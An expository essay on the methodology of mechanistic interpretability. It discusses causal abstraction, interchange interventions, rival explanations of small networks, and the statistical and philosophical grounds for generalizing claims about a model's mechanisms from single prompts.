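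Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments comes from the design of the experiments. If researchers suppress one feature and hold attention fixed, the features it feeds directly are almost certain to change as the graph predicts, because the same weights determine both the link in the graph and the effect of the suppression. The experiment mainly tests whether the change reaches later features and the answer. For 36+59, suppressing "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" should weaken "sum ends in 5" almost automatically, so the effect on the answer is more informative. When researchers suppressed this feature, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still computed the sum's rough size but had lost the last digit.

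Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually changed a whole supernode, checked only whether later activity rose or fell, and reported results from whichever layer gave the largest effect. A graph implies much more, including how strongly each feature affects each other feature at each layer. If a supernode has six features and suppressing all six changes the answer, any one of them could still be irrelevant. Setting features to negative values is also artificial, because a transcoder feature's activity is never below zero on a real prompt. Since the researchers kept attention patterns fixed, they could not see whether a perturbation would have changed where the model attended.

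### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction provides a stricter test and a formal way to state general claims about a model's algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network's internal state. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the base, and replace the part matched to a variable with the same part from a run on another input, the source. If the network implements the algorithm, making the same swap in the algorithm should give the same answer as the network.

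Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, $V$ one of its variables and $H$ the part of the network matched to $V$. For a domain $D$, the claim requires that

$$N\big(x;\, H \leftarrow H(x')\big) = A\big(x;\, V \leftarrow V(x')\big) \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in D$$

The left side is the network's answer on the base $x$ when researchers set $H$ to the value it took on the source $x'$. The right side is the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. If the algorithm has several variables, the equation must also hold when researchers replace several at once.

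Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds the first two, stores the result and then adds the third. The base is 1+2+3 and the source is 4+5+9. The researcher copies the state that supposedly stores the first result from the source run into the base run. Different accounts of what that state represents predict different answers:

| What the copied state represents | Predicted answer |
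|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The third number | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| The whole sum | 18 |

An answer of 12 would rule out all but two of these accounts. Changing the source to 4+5+7 would distinguish them, because the researcher's account would still predict 12 while the other would predict 10. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, so researchers usually test a sample.

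The experiments on 36+59 used only one base prompt and unnatural values, and the researchers mostly predicted just the direction of the effects. By contrast, an interchange test uses values from real runs, predicts an exact answer and covers a stated domain. The transplant from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt was close to a single test of this kind.

A variable may be spread over many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that swaps have the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. Researchers then report interchange accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the two outputs match.

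*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under matching interventions even if no one knows where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further condition, which assigns a separate block of the network to each one.

### Many explanations of one small network

More than one algorithm may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough to check the possible explanations systematically. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

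The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring every reading to fit the neurons' activity. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid readings.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. So the strict causal test did not determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

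Rival explanations are hard to rule out for XOR because, apart from added noise, it has only four inputs and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source on which to test a swap. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline stopped being statistically significant beyond four gates. But when they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Language models are much larger than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so the toy results don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

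Some evidence comes from real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It also reports that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, produced results that disagreed completely for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that defensible choices of analysis led to different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher can't assume that such circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism.

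Several explanations may also succeed because the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this "overdetermination". Better experiments should not rule out any of these mechanisms, and an accurate account would include them all.

### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

Another problem is that a complicated enough alignment map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that at every layer some state leads to each possible answer.

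The three-number sum shows roughly why. If every input produces a different state, an unrestricted map can encode which inputs the swapped pieces came from. It can then convert the mixture back into a network state that makes the network answer 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately. The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting, in which a method fits its examples without capturing the pattern behind them.

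They also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. For the indirect-object task, they proposed an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, they achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. These models had no method for the task, so the success must have come from the maps.

In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A high score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

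### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but can't bend it. In the same Pythia model, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's improvement during training and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests these scores depend much more on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

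The restriction is reasonable only if models represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found clear examples of this in small networks trained on simple tasks. It also reports a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers consider linear maps from brain activity too permissive and others too restrictive.

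*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps, limited to rotations, failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility. No known class of maps avoids both finding false variables and missing real ones.

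Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether a swap could work by activating a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues called the resulting explanations "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated their maps. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that the explanations still allow people to predict and control the model. This is a good defence of the explanations' usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model normally works in the way described.

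Testing the map on new kinds of input is a more direct safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, interchange accuracy was low because the maps had not captured a general variable for the order of names. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on held-out examples would not have revealed the problem.

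Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem than alignment maps. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce the model's activity, so the training doesn't reward it for matching a particular algorithm, such as a proposed method of addition. Most of the researchers' freedom comes later, when they group features and choose the layer and strength of an intervention. Those choices could make a favoured account look better than it is, but they leave far less room for this than an unrestricted map does.

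### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A replacement model can also match the original on familiar inputs but not on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which type should close, and did so by attending to the most recent bracket still open.

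The researchers simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of nesting. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

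Another simplification made the layer attend to only one bracket at a time. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but on sequences nested more than ten deep it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another, and someone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on the deeper sequences.

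Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that required a precise procedure, such as repeating a name used earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified one attention head that seemed to do this copying, agreement with the original model on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, possibly because other clues in real code help identify the right bracket.

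One explanation is that a simplification keeps what varies most in the data used to make it. In the bracket model, the simplification captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for new patterns. A rare feature that contributes little on ordinary inputs can matter a great deal on unusual ones. The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so their percentages don't apply to transcoders. But a transcoder is also a simplified substitute fitted to a sample of activity, so its agreement with Claude 3.5 Haiku on two-digit sums would be weak evidence that the two agree on much longer sums.

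### Networks trained on group operations

Researchers can overlook part of an algorithm even when the task is mathematically exact and the network is tiny. They have trained small networks to combine the elements of various mathematical groups, then tried to work out how the networks do it. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Examples are the hours on a clock face, combined by addition, and the rearrangements of a row of cards, combined by doing one after the other.

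*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into an element. The trigonometric method that earlier researchers had found for clock-like addition is a special case of this algorithm. Four lines of evidence supported this account. Stander and colleagues published another study of the same setting in 2024.

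Later that year, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) showed that both studies had left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. It gave an account that included this structure and unified the two earlier accounts, and supported it with mathematical proofs about the networks' performance. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit the account at all, so networks trained on the same kind of task can use different methods.

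The 2023 account had passed several tests and was still incomplete. The evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is weaker than the evidence about these networks, because Haiku is much larger and its graphs contain unexplained error nodes. An account of how it adds could therefore pass every perturbation test so far and still leave out an important part of the method.

### When two explanations are the same

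Rival explanations are a problem only if they really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They include the level of detail because they found that leaving it out leads to absurd results about which algorithms are equivalent.

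Their method compares two models without requiring anyone to say what algorithm either one uses. It makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. Each of $n$ rounds includes one such comparison for each model. If $s$ is the number of times a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

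$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models use the same algorithm, each comparison should have a 50% chance of favouring the variant. On average, one of the two comparisons in each round favours it, so $s/n$ is 1 and the score is 1. If the models use different algorithms, both comparisons should always favour the variant, so $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers did little to show which algorithm each one used. The score reflected how closely related the algorithms were. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other,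 networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

On the indirect-object task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family, although a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. The method still depends on identifying the parts that don't matter for the task, and it measures similarity with linear maps, so the earlier difficulties remain. It can show that two models probably share an algorithm, but not what the algorithm is.

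Researchers also disagree about whether a model must have a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a unique ideal explanation on a given range of inputs, and that a faithful account must match the model's intermediate states at every layer as well as its answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to support prediction or control. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The two positions are compatible, because a model could have a unique ideal explanation that current tests fail to single out.

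For a general claim about a model's algorithm, the most important rivals are those that give different results for some input or swap in the stated domain. An interchange test on the right pair of inputs can rule one out, as the swap from 4+5+7 did for the three-number sum. Rivals that agree on every input and swap in the domain predict the model equally well there, but functional transparency requires knowing which algorithm the model follows. Someone who can't choose between these rivals knows only what they have in common. For 36+59, that currently includes the separate paths for rough size and last digit, but not the rule that combines them.

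## What licenses a general claim from single cases

Even if researchers knew exactly how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they would need a reason to expect the same steps on 41+27, because they could know everything about one run without knowing how similar the other runs are. Single cases can sometimes support general claims, though. Chemists generalize from a few samples of a substance to all of it, and they are usually right.

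### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. One is that, since some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, all do. The other is that, since some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all do. The first is so secure that chemistry books report the melting points of elements from a few measurements, while the second is fragile.

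Norton holds that facts about the subject, rather than the form of the inference, license such generalizations. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, so one sample is a good guide to the rest. No similar fact holds for wax, which is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The fact needs to cover only the property being generalized, so it doesn't matter that lumps of bismuth differ in shape. It can also have exceptions. Sulfur has several forms with different melting points, but a chemist who knows which form a sample has can still generalize about that form.

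On this account, researchers can make an inference safer by collecting more samples or by learning more about what kind of thing the samples are. Before chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they had trouble knowing which properties all samples of a substance would share. Norton describes relying on such knowledge as moving the risk from a general rule of inference to a particular fact, which people can investigate. That fact rests on earlier inductions, which rest on others. Norton regards tracing them back as ordinary scientific work but leaves open where the chain ends.

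### Which facts could license a claim about a model

A language model uses the same weights on every prompt, but that isn't enough to justify a general claim from a single case. Program A also runs the same code on every input, yet it handles small and large numbers differently. Shared weights support only a narrower claim about the direct effect of a feature wherever it is active.

Researchers can apply this claim only if they know where the feature is active. They know this for two-digit addition because Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums. If their label is right, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active on the 100 sums whose first number ends in 6 and whose second ends in 9. Together with the shared weights, this supports a claim about one link on those 100 sums, or 1% of the domain. Extending the claim to the other sums would require another fact that no single graph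 could provide, such as that the model has a similar feature for every pair of final digits.

Branching, where the model uses different methods for different inputs, could defeat the inference from one case to a general claim. If the model recalls the answer to 20+30 from memory, explaining how it computes 36+59 provides little evidence about how it handles 20+30. Parallel heuristics cause a different problem, because the same features may be active on two sums but differ in importance. For example, the last-digit path might decide one answer and the rough-size path the other.

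Exceptions are less of a problem once researchers know about them. GPT-2 small, for example, uses one of two methods to find the name that isn't repeated, depending on which name comes first. Someone who knows this can generalize across prompts with the same name order, as a chemist can across samples of the same form of sulfur. But the graph of one prompt leaves out inactive features, so it is little help in spotting unknown exceptions.

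### Inferring from one patient

Neuropsychologists have debated a similar inference since the 1980s. Their evidence includes patients whose brain damage impaired one ability and spared another, such as a stroke patient who can no longer read but still recognizes faces. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) argued for studying such patients one at a time. Generalizing from one patient to everyone requires an assumption, just as generalizing from one sample of bismuth requires assuming that samples of an element are alike. The assumption, called universality, is that before any damage, people share the same mental organization in the area under study. If it holds, two patients with different injuries started with the same system, and evidence from either is evidence about it.

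In *The case against the case against group studies*, Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) rejected the view that only studies of single patients allow inferences about normal minds. They thought it more useful to ask how researchers should form the abstractions that a theory of cognition needs.

*Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (Goldberg, 1995) attacked the assumption of universality. One patient can prove that a pattern of impairment exists, as the couplet does for planning, but not that the pattern is common or reveals how all minds work. Goldberg, a native Russian speaker, reported losing household words in English and abstract words in Russian when tired, and had never learned the names of fish or flowers in either language. If Goldberg had had a stroke, a neuropsychologist might have mistaken these gaps, which came from one person's history, for evidence about the structure of the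 brain.

Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, showed how much the choice of patients matters. Most famous cases came to researchers' attention because of an unusual symptom. Rice and colleagues instead recruited 64 people by the location of their stroke, whatever their symptoms, and tested how well each recognized words, objects and faces:

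| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| No impairment | 21 |
| Words, objects and faces all impaired | 22 |
| Two of the three impaired | 15 |
| Only words impaired | 6 |
| Only objects or only faces impaired | 0 |

The selective cases are real, but anyone who had read only about them would have expected many more. Rice and colleagues note as a limitation that strokes in this region may miss an area important for faces.

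Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, argue that an investigator who picks one patient still faces the variation between patients but has no way to estimate it. They accept that researchers sometimes want a special group, and recommend saying how they obtained it. In one study they describe, researchers looked for people with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder, who were better at the past tense of irregular verbs than of regular ones. Only 10 of 50 patients qualified, and the researchers published both numbers, so others could see that the pattern was not typical. Similarly, Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, hold that how a sample is selected limits the theoretical claims it can support.

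Every run of a language model comes from the same network, so researchers who study one model have to estimate the variation between prompts. They need something like universality only when they extend a result to other models, and there the assumption is doubtful. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all performed a task with 100% accuracy. It measured the smallest set of components that carried the relevant variable in at least about 90% of swaps. That set had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

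### Stability under change

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* gives a more precise account of what a general claim should achieve. Woodward argues that explaining something means showing how it would have been different if other things had been different. This requires generalizations that are invariant, meaning that they stay true under certain changes. Invariance comes in degrees. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it holds until the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring, and below that weight the rule explains the spring's length.

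Researchers can test the link from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "sum ends in 5" by changing the first feature and checking whether the second responds. They can then repeat the test with other tens digits, other wordings or no plus sign. The experiment on the *Polymer* citation was one such test, and the feature played the same role in a very different context.

A mechanism's stability is separate from its frequency. It could operate on every sum written with "+" but none written with "plus", or it could be rare but dependable wherever it occurs. Anyone making a general claim should therefore state which prompts it covers and under which changes it should still hold.

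Circuits that researchers find automatically often fail such tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the strength of the noise added to GPT-2 small and obtained different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts for the same behaviour. The model's mechanism may be stable and the search methods may be at fault, but a researcher can't tell from one such circuit. *Certified Circuits* proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same when a limited part of the dataset changes.

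### How many prompts are enough

Researchers who know of no licensing fact can still draw prompts at random and count. Suppose a share $p$ of the prompts in a domain lacks the mechanism. A random prompt has it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent random prompts all have it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

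If a larger share than this lacked the mechanism, a perfect result would have been less than 5% likely. For the 10,000 two-digit sums, the bound works out as follows:

| Random prompts, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share without it | Sums that could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 12 | 22% | about 2,200 |
| 59 | 5% | about 500 |
| 299 | 1% | about 100 |

One graph is therefore almost no evidence of how often the model uses the same mechanism. A chemist can generalize more safely from one sample of bismuth, but only because of what chemists already know about elements. As more cases are checked without finding an exception, the upper bound on the share of exceptions falls quickly at first and then slowly. For larger samples it is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases checked. The bound doesn't identify the exceptions. After 299 successes, up to about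 100 sums could still work differently, and 20+30 could be one of them.

With one failure in 59 prompts, the calculation still gives a bound on the failure rate, but the bound rises from 5% to about 8%. The failure also refutes the claim that the model uses the mechanism on every prompt, so the researchers can claim only that it does so on most.

### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that a prompt lacking the mechanism is as likely to be sampled as any other. This assumption fails if the prompts are hand-picked or if only prompts with readable graphs are included. If a quarter of the prompts in the domain have readable graphs, and the mechanism is found in 59 of 59 sampled from that quarter, about 76% of all prompts could still lack it.

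Loose criteria cause a similar problem. If the test wrongly finds the mechanism in a share $f$ of the prompts that lack it, the bound becomes

$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{1 - f}$$

With 59 successes, the bound is 5% for a perfect test, 10% if $f$ is 0.5, and about 50% if $f$ is 0.9. If a researcher counted any graph with features for "this is a math problem" as a success, $f$ would be close to 1 for sums, and testing more prompts would barely lower the bound.

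The bound also fails if researchers restart the count after every failure, because they will eventually get 59 successes in a row even if a tenth of prompts lack the mechanism. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop. These intervals are wider because they allow for a lucky result at every check. Researchers who test many candidate mechanisms and report the best one also need a correction. A simple one is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, bounding the failure rate at 5% then takes 117 successes in a row instead of 59.

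Asiaee applied the intervals to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each test disrupted the model's run on a sentence, restored only the circuit's activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name recovered. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97% of that preference on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 95%. A circuit of only three heads met the same standard after 840 tests, so the certificate doesn't show which circuit is the mechanism. An average of 95% could mean 95% recovery on every sentence, or complete recovery on most sentences and none on a few.

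The range of interventions matters as much as the range of prompts. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test randomly replaced the values of kept units with their values on another image. The simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the two networks work alike is therefore incomplete without the replacement probability. Asiaee adds that good estimates don't settle whether the chosen measure captures the causal structure researchers care about.

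### A general claim about a small transformer

Researchers have justified some general claims about small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts this study among the work that extended circuit research to language models.

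According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds using rotations at a few different frequencies, much as GPT-J does in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. As evidence, they found periodic patterns in both the weights and the activations, and showed that the formula for these rotations closely matched the network's output scores. Performance collapsed when they removed the few frequencies in their account, while removing the others did no harm. They could run every sum, so they didn't need to estimate how many they had missed.

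The account also explained grokking, which was outside its original subject. The network memorized its training sums early, but only much later did it suddenly improve at answering unseen sums. Using measures based on the dials, the researchers found that the general method had developed gradually before the improvement became visible.

The claim was well supported for the networks they studied but did not extend to all networks trained on the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could make it learn a different method of clock addition, or several methods in parallel.

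### Proofs that cover every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the mechanisms inside small transformers to prove how well the models perform. The transformers had one attention layer and no MLP blocks, and their task was to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers in a list and 64 possible values for each, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs.

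The most direct way to prove how accurately a network picks the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network and becomes impossible for longer lists. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, in which an attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. For a given kind of list, a computer can calculate from the weights how much more attention the largest number gets in the worst case, and how far copying the other numbers could raise a wrong answer's score. If the right answer still scores highest, the proof covers every list of that kind without running each one.

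A short proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the network's true accuracy, because it uses a worst-case bound wherever it skips a calculation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy. A short proof based on a mistaken explanation will guarantee very little accuracy.

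Norton discusses a limiting case in which the evidence and the licensing fact together entail the conclusion, so accepting the conclusion adds no further risk. A proof from a network's weights comes close to this, but it establishes a level of accuracy and supports a claim about the mechanism only indirectly.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* soon extended the method to networks that combine the elements of groups. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied it to an MLP block in clock-addition networks. They showed that the block's neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the block's behaviour without checking every pair of numbers.

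The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any simple description of a network leaves small remainders with no known pattern, so a proof has to assume that they all favor the wrong answer. Ten remainders of 0.1 could add up to 1 in the worst case, although with random signs they would typically total about 0.3. In a deep network, these worst cases accumulate over layers until the guarantee is worthless. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku misses about a fifth of the MLP activity by its standard measure of error, so a worst-case proof built on it would probably guarantee nothing useful.

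Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly responded by seeking weaker guarantees. According to *Certified Circuits*, Hadad and colleagues use formal verification to certify a given circuit for small changes to an input, so the guarantee covers only nearby inputs. Asiaee's certificates work on a complete language model, GPT-2 small, but they are statistical and concern averages. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuits on prompts that weren't used to find or select them, and includes models with known computations that researchers can compare the circuits with. These methods make general claims easier to test in language models, but they don't provide a guarantee for every input, as the proofs for the small networks did.

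### What each claim requires

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the insides of models and found that roughly half can be read as stronger than their evidence supports. In a typical case, an experiment shows that changing some components affects the output on the tested prompts, and the paper describes this as finding "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. Their count depends on how they ranked words such as "encodes" and "mediates".

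The list below runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| On this run, these steps contributed to the output. | A graph of the run, with the important steps confirmed by changing features in the original model |
| The model does this on at least one prompt. | The same evidence |
| Wherever these two features are active, one affects the other in this way. | The fixed weight between them, and tests in the original model on varied prompts where both are active |
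| These particular prompts share a mechanism. | Transplants between them that have the predicted effects, and a comparison with similar prompts that need a different computation |
| The mechanism operates on at least 95% of the domain. | 59 random prompts with no failures, a strict criterion chosen beforehand, and unreadable graphs counted as failures |
| The model does this throughout the domain. | A stated procedure that correctly predicts results on unseen prompts, together with a check of every input, a proof from the weights, or a well-supported fact that rules out exceptions |
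| Other models do it too. | The same evidence from those models |

To support a claim about the whole domain, researchers should write down their predictions before running the prompts. Otherwise they can adjust the labels, the groups of features or the strength of an intervention until the account fits. The predictions should be specific. "The answer will change" is likely to be true after almost any large intervention, whatever the mechanism. A prediction of the new last digit has about a one in ten chance of being right by luck, and three such predictions have about a one in a thousand chance of all being right.

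The most useful prompts are ones for which rival accounts lead to different predictions. For addition, these include sums the model might have memorized, such as 20+30, and sums for which its estimate of size is poor enough to conflict with the last digit. Predicted mistakes are especially good evidence, because they don't follow from the mere claim that the model adds correctly. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would cause their model to make mistakes.
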